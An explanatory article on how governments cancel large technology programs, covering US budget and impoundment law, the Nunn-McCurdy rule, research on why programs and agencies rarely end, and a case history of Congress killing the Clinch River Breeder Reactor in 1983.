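# Cancellations of large state technology programs and what made them possible

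## What counts as cancelling a state technology program, and who can do it?

Governments pay for technologies that private firms will not build on their own, such as reactors, particle accelerators, space rockets and missile defenses. They usually do this through a program, a funded effort to build or operate one technology, with its own budget line, managers and contractors. A program has a sponsor inside the government, which is the agency, service or leader that requests its money and defends it. It also acquires a constituency of contractors, workers, regions, legislators and scientists who gain from it. Some programs are cancelled before they deliver anything by a person or body with the authority to stop them, often after years of work and billions in spending.

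A termination is a decision that ends a program's work for good. In October 1993 the US Congress stopped the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, and nobody completed it. Newspapers also use "cancelled" for decisions that let a program continue in some form. In a delay, the work pauses or slows and can resume, as when the US Interior Department paused its program for large-scale water recycling in 2025. In a downsizing, the program continues but produces less, as when the US Navy built three Zumwalt-class destroyers after once planning 32. Succession is harder to spot, because the program ends in name while its work passes to a new program or office. In 1993 the Clinton administration replaced the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, which ran President Reagan's missile-defense research, with a Ballistic Missile Defense Organization that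 carried on much of the same work.

The categories can overlap. A delay that lasts longer than a program's funding is in practice a termination, and much of the American law on withheld funds exists to stop presidents from ending programs this way.

### The American budget year

A decision point is a stage at which one person or body can stop a program by refusing approval or money. The United States has many. Its fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September, and agencies start work on each year's budget request more than a year before that year begins.

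| Stage | Who holds the decision | How a program can stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Agency request, due the September of the year before | Head of the sponsoring agency | The agency leaves the program out |
| President's budget, due in early February | The president, through the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | The budget asks for nothing, or only for closing costs |
| Authorization | Committees for the subject (armed services, science, energy), then both chambers and the president | The law omits or forbids the program |
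| Appropriation, due by 1 October | Appropriations committees, then both chambers and the president | The law gives no money, or only closing costs |
| Apportionment, after the law passes | OMB, which releases the money in portions | OMB holds money back, within legal limits |
| Contract | The agency and its contracting officers | The agency awards nothing, or ends the contract "for convenience" and pays a settlement |

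The president's budget is a request, so Congress can restore a program he left out or strike one he wanted. Congress acts through two separate laws, an authorization that permits a program and an appropriation that funds it. The appropriation matters more, because Congress regularly funds programs whose authorization has lapsed, while an authorized program that gets no new money has to close once its earlier funds run out.

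In theory every program therefore faces a new vote each year, but Congress often misses the October date and passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly carries the previous year's funding forward. International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that by 30 November 2026 none of the twelve annual spending bills for fiscal year 2027 had become law, and the government was running on a stopgap due to expire on 11 December. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reported that OMB was preparing for another stopgap to last until 31 March. OMB had asked for exceptions to the flat funding, including $2 billion more for Artemis, NASA's Moon program, and $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense. A stopgap hurts programs that need to grow, but it helps programs at risk of cancellation because their funding continues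 while Congress remains undecided.

Defense programs also need approval inside the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) describes three milestones, at which an official called the milestone decision authority must approve a program's entry into technology development, engineering and production. For the most expensive or complex programs, that official is usually the under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment.

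### What a president can do alone

A president who wants to end a program can leave it out of his budget request without anyone's approval. He can also veto the appropriation, though this also rejects everything else in the bill. He is not allowed to sign the bill and then decline to spend the money because he dislikes the program. Richard Nixon did this repeatedly, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974.

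An impoundment is any action or inaction by the executive branch that delays or withholds money that Congress has enacted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), an audit agency that works for Congress, polices the law on impoundments, and GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* sets out two lawful kinds. A deferral is a temporary hold. The president may use one to provide for contingencies, to capture savings from greater efficiency or changed requirements, or where another law specifically allows it, but not because he disagrees with the program. He must release the money before the fiscal year ends. A rescission is a permanent cancellation. The president may propose one because of a policy disagreement, but Congress has to agree. He sends Congress a special message, may freeze the money for 45 days of continuous congressional session, and must release it if Congress has not passed a rescission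 bill by then.

Under the ordinary rescission procedure, a program survives if Congress does nothing. The procedure can still work when the president's party controls both chambers, because a rescission bill moves on an expedited timetable and senators cannot filibuster it. Congress approved roughly $9 billion of cuts this way in 2025, according to the Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026).

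The Trump administration has tried to reverse that default. In a "pocket rescission", the president asks Congress to cancel funds fewer than 45 days before they expire, then withholds them until they do. In August 2025 he did this to $4.9 billion in foreign aid, the first pocket rescission since 1977. He did it again on 25 September 2026 to about $810 million for refugee services, education grants, housing counseling and other domestic programs. Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* reports that five days remained in the fiscal year and the House was out of session until after the November election, so Congress had almost no way to respond.

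Whether this is legal depends on how a gap in the statute is read. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* describes the two readings. OMB argues that Congress expressly barred deferrals from running past the end of the fiscal year and chose not to do the same for rescissions. GAO replies that a president who can withhold money until it expires can in effect repeal a spending law by himself, and it compares the tactic to the line-item veto, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Clinton v. City of New York*. GAO's argument also looks stronger on the text, because the act requires that the money become available again unless Congress passes a bill, and expired money cannot. GAO has conceded that its position changed before it settled on this view in 2018. In *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), it applied the same reasoning to the September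 2026 message within four days.

A GAO opinion does not itself release funds, however, and it is uncertain who can sue. The act allows the head of GAO, the comptroller general, to sue for the release of funds. In August 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that only the comptroller general can sue under the act, according to Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025). The following month the Supreme Court let the administration keep the foreign aid frozen. In an order quoted by SCOTUSblog, the Court held that the government had made a sufficient showing that the act bars suits by the recipients. It called this a "preliminary view", and it has not ruled on whether pocket rescissions are lawful. The Court also relied on the president's authority over foreign relations, according to CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress*, and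 that reasoning would not easily apply to a reactor or a supercomputer.

If only GAO can sue, who leads it matters a great deal. Talking Points Memo's *One Agency Has Been Calling Out Trump's Illegal Impoundment* reported in December 2025 that comptroller general Gene Dodaro was about to retire and that the president would nominate his successor, subject to Senate confirmation. Critics feared the agency would become less outspoken. The September 2026 decision suggests that GAO's legal position, at least, has held.

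Several states, an association of education grant recipients and a group of housing organizations challenged the domestic cuts of 2026 in court within days. Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026) reported on 2 October that the judge in the housing case had paused the deadline for cancelling those grants.

The administration has also tried routes other than pocket rescissions, and has often lost in court. In the summer of 2026 a federal judge in Boston gave a group of states a final victory over grant terminations. According to Larson's *States win suit over Trump administration termination of grants*, the judge held that agencies may set new priorities before they award a grant, but may not use them afterwards to cancel awards already made. In September, in a case about education research, another court rejected OMB's practice of attaching binding policy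 conditions to the money it apportions. Yet Education Week's *Trump's Education Funding Maneuvers Were Illegal, Judges Rule* (2026) reports that OMB was still withholding more than $465 million from the research institute concerned. An appeals court upheld most of the orders against the administration's blanket spending freeze of 2025 but struck out the instruction to pay specific sums to the states, according to Law & Crime's *Appeals court signs off on blocking Trump's 'categorical' spending freeze*. Recipients can win in court and still wait a long time for the money, and a program that has to keep engineers on a payroll may not last that long.

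Congress may settle some of this itself. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a liberal research group, says in *Congress Must Enact Strong Guardrails for 2027 in Spending Bills* (2026) that the limits in the 2026 spending laws were narrow, and that the administration frequently ignored those that lacked enforcement or sat in non-binding report language. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January. In *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), Akin expects their lead appropriators to insist on restrictions on pocket rescissions. A bill from Representative Brendan Boyle would require OMB to release funds at least 90 days before they expire. Any such law needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

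It is uncertain how much these methods could affect a large technology program. Pocket rescissions have so far targeted aid, education and social services, and they work only on money that is about to expire. Congress usually makes defense research money available for two years and procurement money for three, and much of the Energy Department's money never expires. A president could use these methods to restrict funding for a weapons or science program, but would struggle to end one with a single message in late September.

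### The Nunn-McCurdy rule

Defense programs are also subject to a rule meant to make the government consider termination when costs climb. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Dave McCurdy introduced it in 1982. It covers major programs, which for research and development means those expected to cost more than $525 million in 2020 dollars. It measures growth in unit cost against both the program's original baseline estimate and its current one.

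- Growth of 15% over the current estimate or 30% over the original is a "significant" breach, and the Pentagon must notify Congress.
- Growth of 25% over the current estimate or 50% over the original is a "critical" breach, which puts the program's survival in question.

Since Congress changed the law in 2009, a program that has a critical breach is presumed to be terminated. To rebut that presumption, the defense secretary must certify within 60 days of the breach report that the program is essential to national security, no cheaper alternative would do, the new cost estimate is reasonable, and management can control costs. The Pentagon must then explain the root cause of the breach, restructure the program, and withdraw its last milestone approval, which the program must then obtain again.

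Secretaries usually certify programs after a critical breach. *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, a Congressional Research Service report, counts 37 breaches from 2007 to 2015, 24 of them critical. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group, says the rule ended only four of the programs in that count. POGO treats the 37 breaches as 37 programs, though a program can breach more than once. If its figure of four is correct, about one critical breach in six led to termination. The F-35 fighter continued after its cost nearly doubled. These outcomes are not very surprising, since the official who must certify a program runs the department that asked for it.

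Cutting an order can also cause a breach, because the development cost is spread over fewer units. Suppose a ship costs $9 billion to develop and $1 billion apiece to build. Ten ships come to $1.9 billion each. If the Navy cuts the order to three, each comes to $4 billion, and the program is in critical breach although no ship has become more expensive to build. The Congressional Research Service found that cuts of this kind directly caused some of the breaches between 2012 and 2021, so a breach is not necessarily a sign of mismanagement.

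The rule also has gaps that matter for new technologies. It applies only within the Defense Department, and the legal definition of a major program excludes any "highly sensitive classified program".

### Where there are fewer decision points

In a parliamentary system, the people who propose the budget normally have the votes to pass it, so disputes over a program happen mostly inside the cabinet. In April 1965, the British government cancelled the TSR-2 strike aircraft, which had already flown. Ministers decided this among themselves, and the chancellor announced it to the House of Commons in his budget speech. The aircraft's defenders had no separate appropriations committee to appeal to.

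In a one-party state, even fewer people can cancel a program. In the Soviet Union, the party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers started and stopped major programs by decree, on the advice of a small circle of defense-industry officials and rival chief designers. No independent legislature could restore the money, and no contractor could sue for it. But a designer who kept the leadership's favor had little to fear from anyone else, so a failing program could continue for years if the leaders chose not to stop it.

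## Why are government programs so hard to end, and how often does it happen?

Many officials and legislators have the power to stop a program, but they seldom use it. The political scientist Eugene Bardach observed in the 1970s that ending a policy is "not often attempted and it rarely succeeds", and *Testing theories of policy growth* repeats his judgment.

### DeLeon's six obstacles

In *A theory of termination in the policy process*, Peter deLeon (1977), a political scientist at the research institute RAND, gave six reasons why government organizations and policies last so long. The isolation of leprosy patients illustrates several of them. For decades US law allowed the government to detain these patients, mostly at a federal hospital in Carville, Louisiana. Effective drugs arrived in the 1940s, but legislators in the US and Japan abolished compulsory isolation only in the 1980s and 1990s,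 according to Sato and Frantz (2005) in *Termination of the leprosy isolation policy in the US and Japan*.

DeLeon called one obstacle intellectual reluctance, meaning that people avoid thinking about the end of something they built because they dislike doing so. When Congress rewrote the public health laws in 1944, it copied the leprosy provisions of 1917 word for word, apparently without discussion, even though a doctor at Carville had begun trials of the first effective drug three years earlier.

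Institutional permanence is the tendency of organizations to outlast the reasons for creating them, because governments design them to last. Carville, the federal leprosy hospital in Louisiana, could stay open without anyone deciding that it should. It had its own regulations, staff legally entitled to one and a half times normal pay, and, by 1945, 369 patients.

Organizations under threat also adapt to survive, which deLeon called dynamic conservatism. The US government set up a helium reserve in the 1920s to supply airships. Its managers later found customers in rocketry and research, and the government did not finish selling it until 2024. At the federal leprosy hospital in Carville, Louisiana, officials took down the barbed wire in 1948 and let patients marry in the 1950s, while the agency in charge opposed bills that would have ended compulsory detention.

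Programs are also hard to end because groups organize to save them, forming anti-termination coalitions. These can include a policy's supposed victims. In 1953 a new director at Carville told patients who did not need hospital care to leave. Some feared losing their homes and jobs, and sent lawyers to lobby in Washington. Three years later his successor promised that nobody would have to leave against their will.

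Legal obstacles include the limits on impoundment and the court rulings on cancelled grants. People who relied on a program may also have legal claims. *The Relationship Between Termination of Policies and Contract Law* (Carhart, 1975) points to a doctrine called promissory estoppel, under which a court can enforce a promise without a contract if someone made substantial changes because of it, such as starting job training.

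DeLeon's last obstacle is high start-up costs. Whoever wants to end a program has to put in political effort, and often money, before saving anything. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, give the example of Republican efforts to abolish the Energy Department in 1996. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary testified that this would raise costs in the short term and save little later, since most of the department's programs would continue elsewhere. She cited a Congressional Budget Office study of an earlier proposal, which found savings of only $3.5 million, from closing the secretary's office. O'Leary had an interest in that conclusion, but many studies also find that reorganizations rarely save what their backers promise.

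DeLeon's remedy was to give agencies internal incentives to evaluate their own programs and end the bad ones. Hill, Glennan and Bodilly (1986), in *Obstacles to the Termination of Air Force Activities*, suggested one such incentive. If budget cuts were coming anyway, the Air Force might keep more control over its missions by choosing which activities to end. This incentive works only if the agency believes outsiders will otherwise impose cuts.

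### How spending creates defenders

The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll explained in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991) why large technology programs are especially hard to end. They studied six federal efforts to develop commercial technology, including a supersonic airliner, the Space Shuttle, synthetic fuels and the Clinch River reactor.

In the research stage, contracts are small and few legislators have a stake in them. Once a program starts building a prototype or a demonstration plant, spending rises steeply and goes to particular districts. Their representatives then have a reason to vote for the program whatever its technical prospects. Engineers discover many of the most expensive problems during construction, so these problems tend to appear after the program has gained most of its supporters. Legislators who face elections also want visible results, which pushes programs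 into construction before the research is ready.

The same process works outside technology. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that policies last longer when they lead firms or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse. He thinks a program's survival depends more on organized interest groups than on its poll numbers when it passes.

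Programs with a constituency can still be cancelled. Congress stopped funding the supersonic airliner in 1971 and the Clinch River breeder reactor in 1983, when both already had large contracts. Cohen and Noll's theory explains why such decisions come late but is less useful for predicting when.

### Escalating commitment

Psychologists offer another explanation for why programs are cancelled late. People often invest more in a failing project because of what they have already invested, even though the money already spent (a sunk cost) is gone whatever they decide. Researchers call this escalation of commitment.

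In 1976, Barry Staw tested whether people put more money into a failing choice when they had made it themselves. He had 240 business students play an executive allocating research and development money. Half chose which of two company divisions would receive $10 million, and the other half learned that someone else had chosen. Staw then told them the chosen division had done well or badly, and asked how much of another $20 million it should get. Students who had made the choice themselves and seen it fail gave the most, about $13 million on average. The other groups gave roughly $8 million to $9.5 million.

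In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked students about a company developing an aircraft that radar could not detect. The company had spent most of a $10 million budget, and the project was 90% complete, when a rival began selling a better aircraft. Of 48 students, 41 said the company should finish. In another group, only 10 of 60 said a company should spend $1 million to start developing such an aircraft against the same competition.

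These were students spending imaginary money, whereas a legislature is made up of many people with different motives. A senator may cite sunk costs to persuade voters without believing the argument. Evidence from real programs is weaker but points the same way. In interviews for *It's good to feel like you're doing something*, US state health staff said that inertia and reluctance to lose money already spent kept ineffective programs going. A survey of local health departments, *Perspectives on program mis-implementation among U.S. local public health departments*, asked why programs that should have ended had continued. The most common answers were sustained funding (55.6%) and support from policymakers (34.0%). Resistance to change came up only in write-in answers, from eight respondents. This suggests that money and political support matter more than psychology, although people may not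 notice their own reluctance to give up on a failing program.

Based on Staw's result, a decision-maker who did not start a program should find it easier to stop, so elections and new appointments may make cancellation more likely even when the facts about the program stay the same.

### How often programs and agencies end

A volume from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, repeats the usual view that government agencies are "notoriously hard to kill". The first systematic count seemed to support it. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman listed 175 organizations that existed within federal executive departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or about 85%, still existed in 1973, a loss of roughly a third of one percent a year.

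David Lewis replied to Kaufman in 2002 that many agencies do end. Kaufman had compared the agencies that existed at two dates, so he missed any that opened and closed in between. Lewis followed federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 from their founding, and found that 62% had ended by 1997. Political turnover made agencies more likely to end, and those whose founders had insulated them from political control tended to last longer.

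Carpenter and Lewis used the same data to study how the risk of termination changes with an agency's age. Older theories disagreed. Anthony Downs had argued that the risk is highest at birth and falls as the agency builds support, but if founders protect their creations well, it should start low and rise as the founding coalition breaks up. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, a politician creates an agency without knowing how competent or loyal it will be, and learns mainly from occasional, costly failures. Closing the agency is expensive and hard to reverse, so she waits until the evidence against it outweighs both the cost of closing it and the value of learning more. The risk should therefore rise at first and fall later. In the data, it peaked about five years after creation.

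Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to end when the deficit was high or when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress. The effect of divided government is easy to understand, since more people have to agree. The deficit result is more surprising, because politicians nearly always justify closures by saying they save money. Carpenter and Lewis explain it by the upfront cost of closing an agency, which is hardest to pay when money is short. That reasoning may not apply to a half-built reactor or accelerator, where stopping avoids the large cost of finishing it.

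*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, tracked federal domestic programs, rather than agencies, established between 1971 and 2003. It found that a program was at greater risk when the party balance in Congress moved away from that of the Congress that created it. According to Patashnik's summary of their numbers for the Niskanen Center, in each of its first ten years a program has a 4–5% chance of changing substantially or dying, and a 1% chance of outright termination. About 15% die within 20 years. Patashnik says programs become safer after the first decade, which is consistent with these figures, since a constant 1% annual risk would end about 18% of programs in 20 years.

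| Study | What it followed | What counted as an end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 organizations alive in 1923, checked again in 1973 | Disappearance as a distinct organization, even if its name or duties had changed before | 15% gone after 50 years |
| Lewis | Agencies created 1946–1997, from their founding | Closure, or a reorganization thorough enough to replace the agency | 62% gone by 1997 |
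| Carpenter and Lewis | The same agencies | The same | Highest risk at about five years |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | Domestic programs created 1971–2003 | Outright termination, with major changes counted separately | About 15% gone within 20 years |

Much of the gap between 15% and 62% comes from how the studies were designed. Kaufman's organizations had already survived to 1923, so many of them were past their riskiest years, while Lewis tracked agencies from their creation. Lewis also counted some reorganizations as deaths that Kaufman would have counted as survival. In their review of the field, *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) found that researchers had tested different hypotheses with different methods and definitions.

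Agencies and programs can also end separately. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis, but divided its regulatory duties among three other bodies, so its work continued after the agency ended. The Super Collider, by contrast, was cancelled while the Energy Department carried on.

The program figures are therefore the closest guide for technology programs, though they leave out defense. They suggest that outright termination is uncommon in any given year but not extremely rare over a program's life. About one in six critical Nunn-McCurdy breaches has led to termination, a much higher rate, but those programs were already in serious trouble.

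### Conditions that may make cancellation possible

Researchers know less about why governments do sometimes end programs. DeLeon (1982), in *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, listed three motives, which were saving money, inefficiency and ideology, and thought ideology the most important. But opponents of a program can have all three motives for years and still fail to stop it. The obstacles above suggest eight enabling conditions that are worth testing against individual cases:

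1. A lost sponsor. The sponsor loses power or stops defending the program.
2. A vanished mission. The problem that justified the program goes away. Carville is a warning that the program can continue for decades afterwards.
3. A cheaper substitute. Officials can then end the program without giving up its goal. In the health department survey, 27.7% of respondents blamed a lack of alternatives for programs that had continued too long.
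4. Cost growth shown by a credible outsider. A sponsor can dismiss an opponent's estimate more easily than one from an auditor or an independent panel.
5. Opponents from both ends of politics. A program then has no safe party to shelter behind. The same thing can happen on the other side, as deLeon (1997), in *Afterward*, noted when he described "strange bedfellows" joining forces to prevent terminations.
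6. An opponent who holds a decision point. Critics without one can only persuade.
7. Compensated losers. Severance pay, relocation help or spending on other projects can reduce resistance from people who would otherwise fight.
8. An outside shock, such as an accident, a war or a financial crisis. In a study of major changes in US foreign policy since 1945, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) listed an external crisis among five especially important factors, along with a concerted White House effort to overcome bureaucratic resistance.

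Some of these conditions tend to occur together. An election can remove a sponsor and put an opponent in charge of the budget on the same day, which makes it hard to tell which of the two mattered.

It is impossible to tell which conditions matter by studying only cancelled programs. If nine out of ten cancelled programs had large cost overruns, but so did nine out of ten surviving programs, overruns would not help explain the cancellations. Cost growth is in fact common among survivors, since most programs with a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach continue. Patashnik describes the opposite mistake of looking only at survivors, such as Social Security and the interstate highways, and concluding that government programs are immortal.

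A useful test therefore needs to include programs that faced similar conditions and survived, but few researchers have made that comparison. APPAM's *An Exploration of Policy and Program Termination*, a panel at a public policy conference, noted that deLeon's hypothesis has not been tested enough and that nobody has established the relative importance of the causes. Because only a few technology programs are documented well enough to compare, it is easier to show that a condition was insufficient or unnecessary for cancellation than to say how much it contributed.

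## How did Congress kill the Clinch River Breeder Reactor?

The Clinch River Breeder Reactor was a nuclear power plant that the US government and a group of electric utilities planned to build at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to show that a new type of reactor could produce electricity commercially. The project began in the early 1970s and had cost about $1.7 billion by October 1983, when the Senate refused to give it more money.

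### Why the reactor seemed necessary

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that ordinary reactors use as fuel. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which becomes plutonium, another reactor fuel, after absorbing neutrons. A breeder reactor has a blanket of uranium-238 around its core, and neutrons from the core turn some of the blanket into plutonium. The reactor can produce more fuel than it uses this way, but a separate plant has to extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing.

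This was attractive because officials expected cheap uranium to run out. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency then in charge of nuclear power, forecast about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2008. The agency estimated that American uranium could support less than half of that in ordinary reactors. The forecast was far too high. According to Cochran, Feiveson and von Hippel (2009), in *Fast Reactor Development in the United States*, that much capacity would have supplied four times the electricity the country used in 2008.

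In June 1971 President Nixon promised a working demonstration breeder by 1980. *The Rise and Demise of the Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (Sokolski 2019) argues that he also had a political reason, which was that he wanted a success in big technology after Congress stopped the supersonic airliner that spring. Sokolski later worked in the Senate to end the reactor, so his history is also a participant's account.

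### How the cost grew

The utilities pledged $257 million in 1971, more than half of the expected cost. *The Clinch River Folly* (England, 1982), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that they kept to that figure when the estimate rose the next year. The government therefore had to pay for nearly all later increases. An unnamed industry executive told Heritage that the utilities supported the reactor because it cost them virtually nothing and tested the government's commitment to nuclear power.

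| Date | Estimated total cost | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $400 million | AEC |
| 1972 | $699 million | AEC, from contractors' proposals |
| 1974 | $1.7 billion | AEC, after completing detailed designs |
| 1977 | $2.2 billion | Carter administration |
| May 1981 | $3.2 billion | Energy Department |
| September 1982 | $3.6 billion | Energy Department, largely from its three main contractors' figures |
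| December 1982 | $8 billion to $11 billion | Heritage Foundation |
| September 1983 | About $4.2 billion | GAO, adding $1.66 billion already spent to $2.5 billion still needed |

The early estimates were crude. GAO (1982) explained that the $699 million figure assumed the reactor could replace the boiler in an existing coal-fired power plant. Inflation also accounts for some of the growth in the estimates, because each is in the dollars of its time.

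Heritage's figure is much higher mainly because it includes about $4 billion in interest on government borrowing, which the Energy Department did not normally count. The department had also allowed only $10 million for plutonium fuel, which GAO valued at between $143 million and $1.2 billion.

GAO did not oppose the project, and opponents used its figures more than its conclusions. GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (May 1979) concluded that the evidence favored continuing if the country wanted a strong breeder program. Its *Analysis of the Department of Energy's Clinch River Breeder Reactor Cost Estimate* (December 1982) advised that cost should not be the main consideration for a research project.

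### Why Carter could not stop it

President Carter turned against the reactor within months of taking office in 1977. India had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974 using plutonium it had separated with American help, and Carter feared that commercial breeders would spread plutonium further. He also thought the plant was a poor investment. He told the Senate in the White House's *Veto—S. 1811* (1977) that the expected growth in nuclear power by 2000 had fallen to a third of the 1970 forecast.

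Carter first tried to defer $31.8 million and limit the project to design work. GAO accepted the deferral in June 1977 but found the cutback "substantially inconsistent" with the plan a congressional committee had approved. In July the Senate rejected an amendment by Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat, that would have given the project only $33 million, to close down. Congress then passed a bill authorizing more money, and Carter vetoed it in November.

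The veto did not stop the reactor, because its original authorization from 1970 was still in force. GAO (1978) ruled in March that the administration could spend the project's money only on designing, building and operating the reactor, not on terminating it. Carter needed Congress to change the law or stop the funding, and it did neither. The Harvard Crimson's *Breeder Politics* reported that Senators Henry Jackson and Howard Baker used GAO's finding to keep the project funded without a new authorization.

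Carter delayed the project by suspending licensing, which prevented construction at the site, but contractors continued to design the plant and order parts. In *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement*, he complained that he was "compelled to spend $15 million per month" on the project.

Ronald Reagan supported the reactor and restarted licensing in 1981, although his policy was to cut commercial demonstration projects and fund earlier-stage research. His budget director, David Stockman, had denounced the reactor while in Congress. But Baker, a Republican from Tennessee, had become Senate majority leader, and the plant would bring jobs and contracts to his state.

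### The votes

The tallies below come from Voteview, a database of congressional votes, and from the scorecards of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group, including *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1983). The committee vote comes from The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor* (1981).

| Date | Body | For the reactor | Against | Source |
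|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July 1977 | Senate | 49 | 38 | Voteview |
| 27 September 1979 | Senate | 64 | 33 | Voteview |
| May 1981 | House Science and Technology Committee | 18 | 22 | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 4 November 1981 | Senate | 48 | 46 | Voteview |
| 29 September 1982 | Senate | 49 | 48 | Voteview |
| 16 December 1982 | Senate | 49 | 48 | League of Conservation Voters |
| 26 October 1983 | Senate | 40 | 56 | League of Conservation Voters |

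In May 1981 the House committee rejected the $254 million that the Reagan administration wanted for the reactor for the following year. Conservatives on the committee called the project a waste of money. Congress continued to fund the reactor despite the vote.

By September 1982, workers were clearing the site. The House avoided a vote on the project that month by passing a stopgap funding bill that allowed no amendments, according to Science's *Perils of Clinch River* (1982). In the Senate, the New Hampshire Republican Gordon Humphrey proposed banning any spending on the reactor and lost by one vote, with three senators unsympathetic to the project out of town.

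In December the House removed the reactor's funding, and the Senate voted 49 to 48 to restore it. Negotiators for the two chambers then agreed to pay for engineering and site preparation but not for construction. The Senate also told the Energy Department to find a plan that relied more on private money.

The House voted against further funding in 1983. The Senate Appropriations Committee tried to save the reactor with a $2.5 billion package that included private finance. On 26 October, Humphrey moved to table the committee's proposal, which would reject it without a separate vote on its merits. The Senate agreed by 56 to 40.

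By providing no money for 1984, Congress gave the Energy Department the legal power to end the project, which Carter had lacked. The project's contracts allowed termination if money ran short, and GAO's *Propriety of Energy Department's terminating the Clinch River Breeder Reactor Project* (December 1983) ruled that the lack of funding allowed the department to use that clause. The department still had to pay to close the project.

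### The economic case weakens

Breeders cost more to build than ordinary reactors, so they make economic sense only if they save enough on fuel. Fuel was 10–20% of the cost of electricity from an ordinary reactor, which meant uranium had to become very expensive before a breeder could compete. The Energy Department estimated in 1980 that the price would have to reach $180 to $300 a pound, in 1982 dollars, but it expected a price of only $48 in 1995.

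Demand had also fallen short of the forecasts. Higher electricity prices in the mid-1970s slowed growth in consumption, and utilities cancelled many of the reactors they had ordered. Prospectors found large uranium deposits in Canada and Australia. Forecasts of American nuclear capacity for the year 2000 fell from as much as 1,500 gigawatts to 105, according to England.

The cost of finishing the reactor rose even as work continued. In 1977 Carter put it at $1.4 billion. It was about $2.2 billion at the end of 1980 and $2.5 billion in September 1983, although the government and its partners had spent more than $1 billion in the meantime. Inflation explains part of the increase, but the figures weakened the sunk-cost argument for finishing the reactor.

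These problems help explain why the reactor was vulnerable, but not why Congress killed it in 1983. Carter had made much the same economic case six years earlier, and the Senate had voted against him.

### Taxpayer groups and environmentalists join forces

In the spring of 1982, 15 organizations formed the Taxpayers Coalition Against Clinch River. The wider campaign brought together groups that usually disagreed, such as the Heritage Foundation, the National Taxpayers Union, the Sierra Club and Ralph Nader's Congress Watch. They focused on cost because economic arguments "served as a bridge between liberals and conservatives", in the words of Jill Lancelot of the National Taxpayers Union, quoted in *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Bagged*, an activist's account in Southern Exposure.

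The campaign organized in 30 communities and told people what the money could buy locally. Its supporters sent senators frozen turkeys and thousands of paper lunch bags with slogans such as "Bag the Breeder". In the 1982 elections, three candidates who opposed the reactor won Senate seats.

Conservatives could now oppose the project without seeming hostile to nuclear power, which Humphrey himself supported. Sokolski, who worked for him, says an executive at the reactor manufacturer Combustion Engineering secretly helped the campaign. The executive feared that the breeder would need such large subsidies that the government would in effect take over the nuclear industry.

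Judging by the Senate votes, the coalition probably played a smaller part in the reactor's defeat than its organizers said. Senate support fell most between 1979 and November 1981, from 64 votes to 48, before the coalition existed. The 1980 election, which replaced many senators, took place in that period. The reactor then kept 49 votes throughout the coalition's first year.

The alliance probably mattered more in 1983. Southern Exposure says that eight senators who had supported the reactor in 1982 changed sides. If they hadn't, the final vote would have been tied at 48, and Humphrey's motion would have failed. Sokolski says that all 16 "deciding votes" came from former supporters, but 16 was the winning margin. The reactor's total fell by only nine votes after December 1982, so eight is the more plausible number of senators who switched between the last two votes.

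### The limits of Baker's protection

As majority leader, Baker could bargain for votes, and the project's supporters also traded favors in the House. Sokolski says many members had received public works for their districts in return for backing the reactor and feared losing them if they changed sides.

But Baker's support also made enemies for the reactor. Conservatives were angry with him for helping to pass a tax increase in 1982, and Science reported that some wanted to punish him by ending a project in his state. Sokolski played down this motive at the time, but in his 2019 history he says he persuaded Heritage to oppose the reactor in 1981 by asking why a foundation that disliked Baker was supporting an expensive project in Tennessee. His account is hard to verify and gives him a large part in the outcome. Newspapers were also mocking the reactor as Baker's pet project, which made it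 harder for other senators to defend.

When Baker realized he was losing, he asked David Freeman, a director of the Tennessee Valley Authority, to make the utility's customers pay to finish the plant. Freeman refused. Reagan personally lobbied members of Congress, but this was not enough either.

### The private finance plan

The Energy Department's plan to save the reactor gave wavering senators a new reason to oppose it. In August 1983 the department proposed raising $1 billion of the remaining $2.5 billion cost from private investors. The government would guarantee their investment and give them tax benefits, so taxpayers would still carry most of the risk.

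The financing plan would reduce spending in the short term, but the Congressional Budget Office found that it would cost the government more than paying for the reactor directly. The plan was also a sign that investors would not put money into the breeder without federal protection, twelve years after the utilities had promised to pay more than half. Bumpers told the Senate that the plan was such an unbelievable scam that even a television investigative reporter would hang up on anyone who described it.

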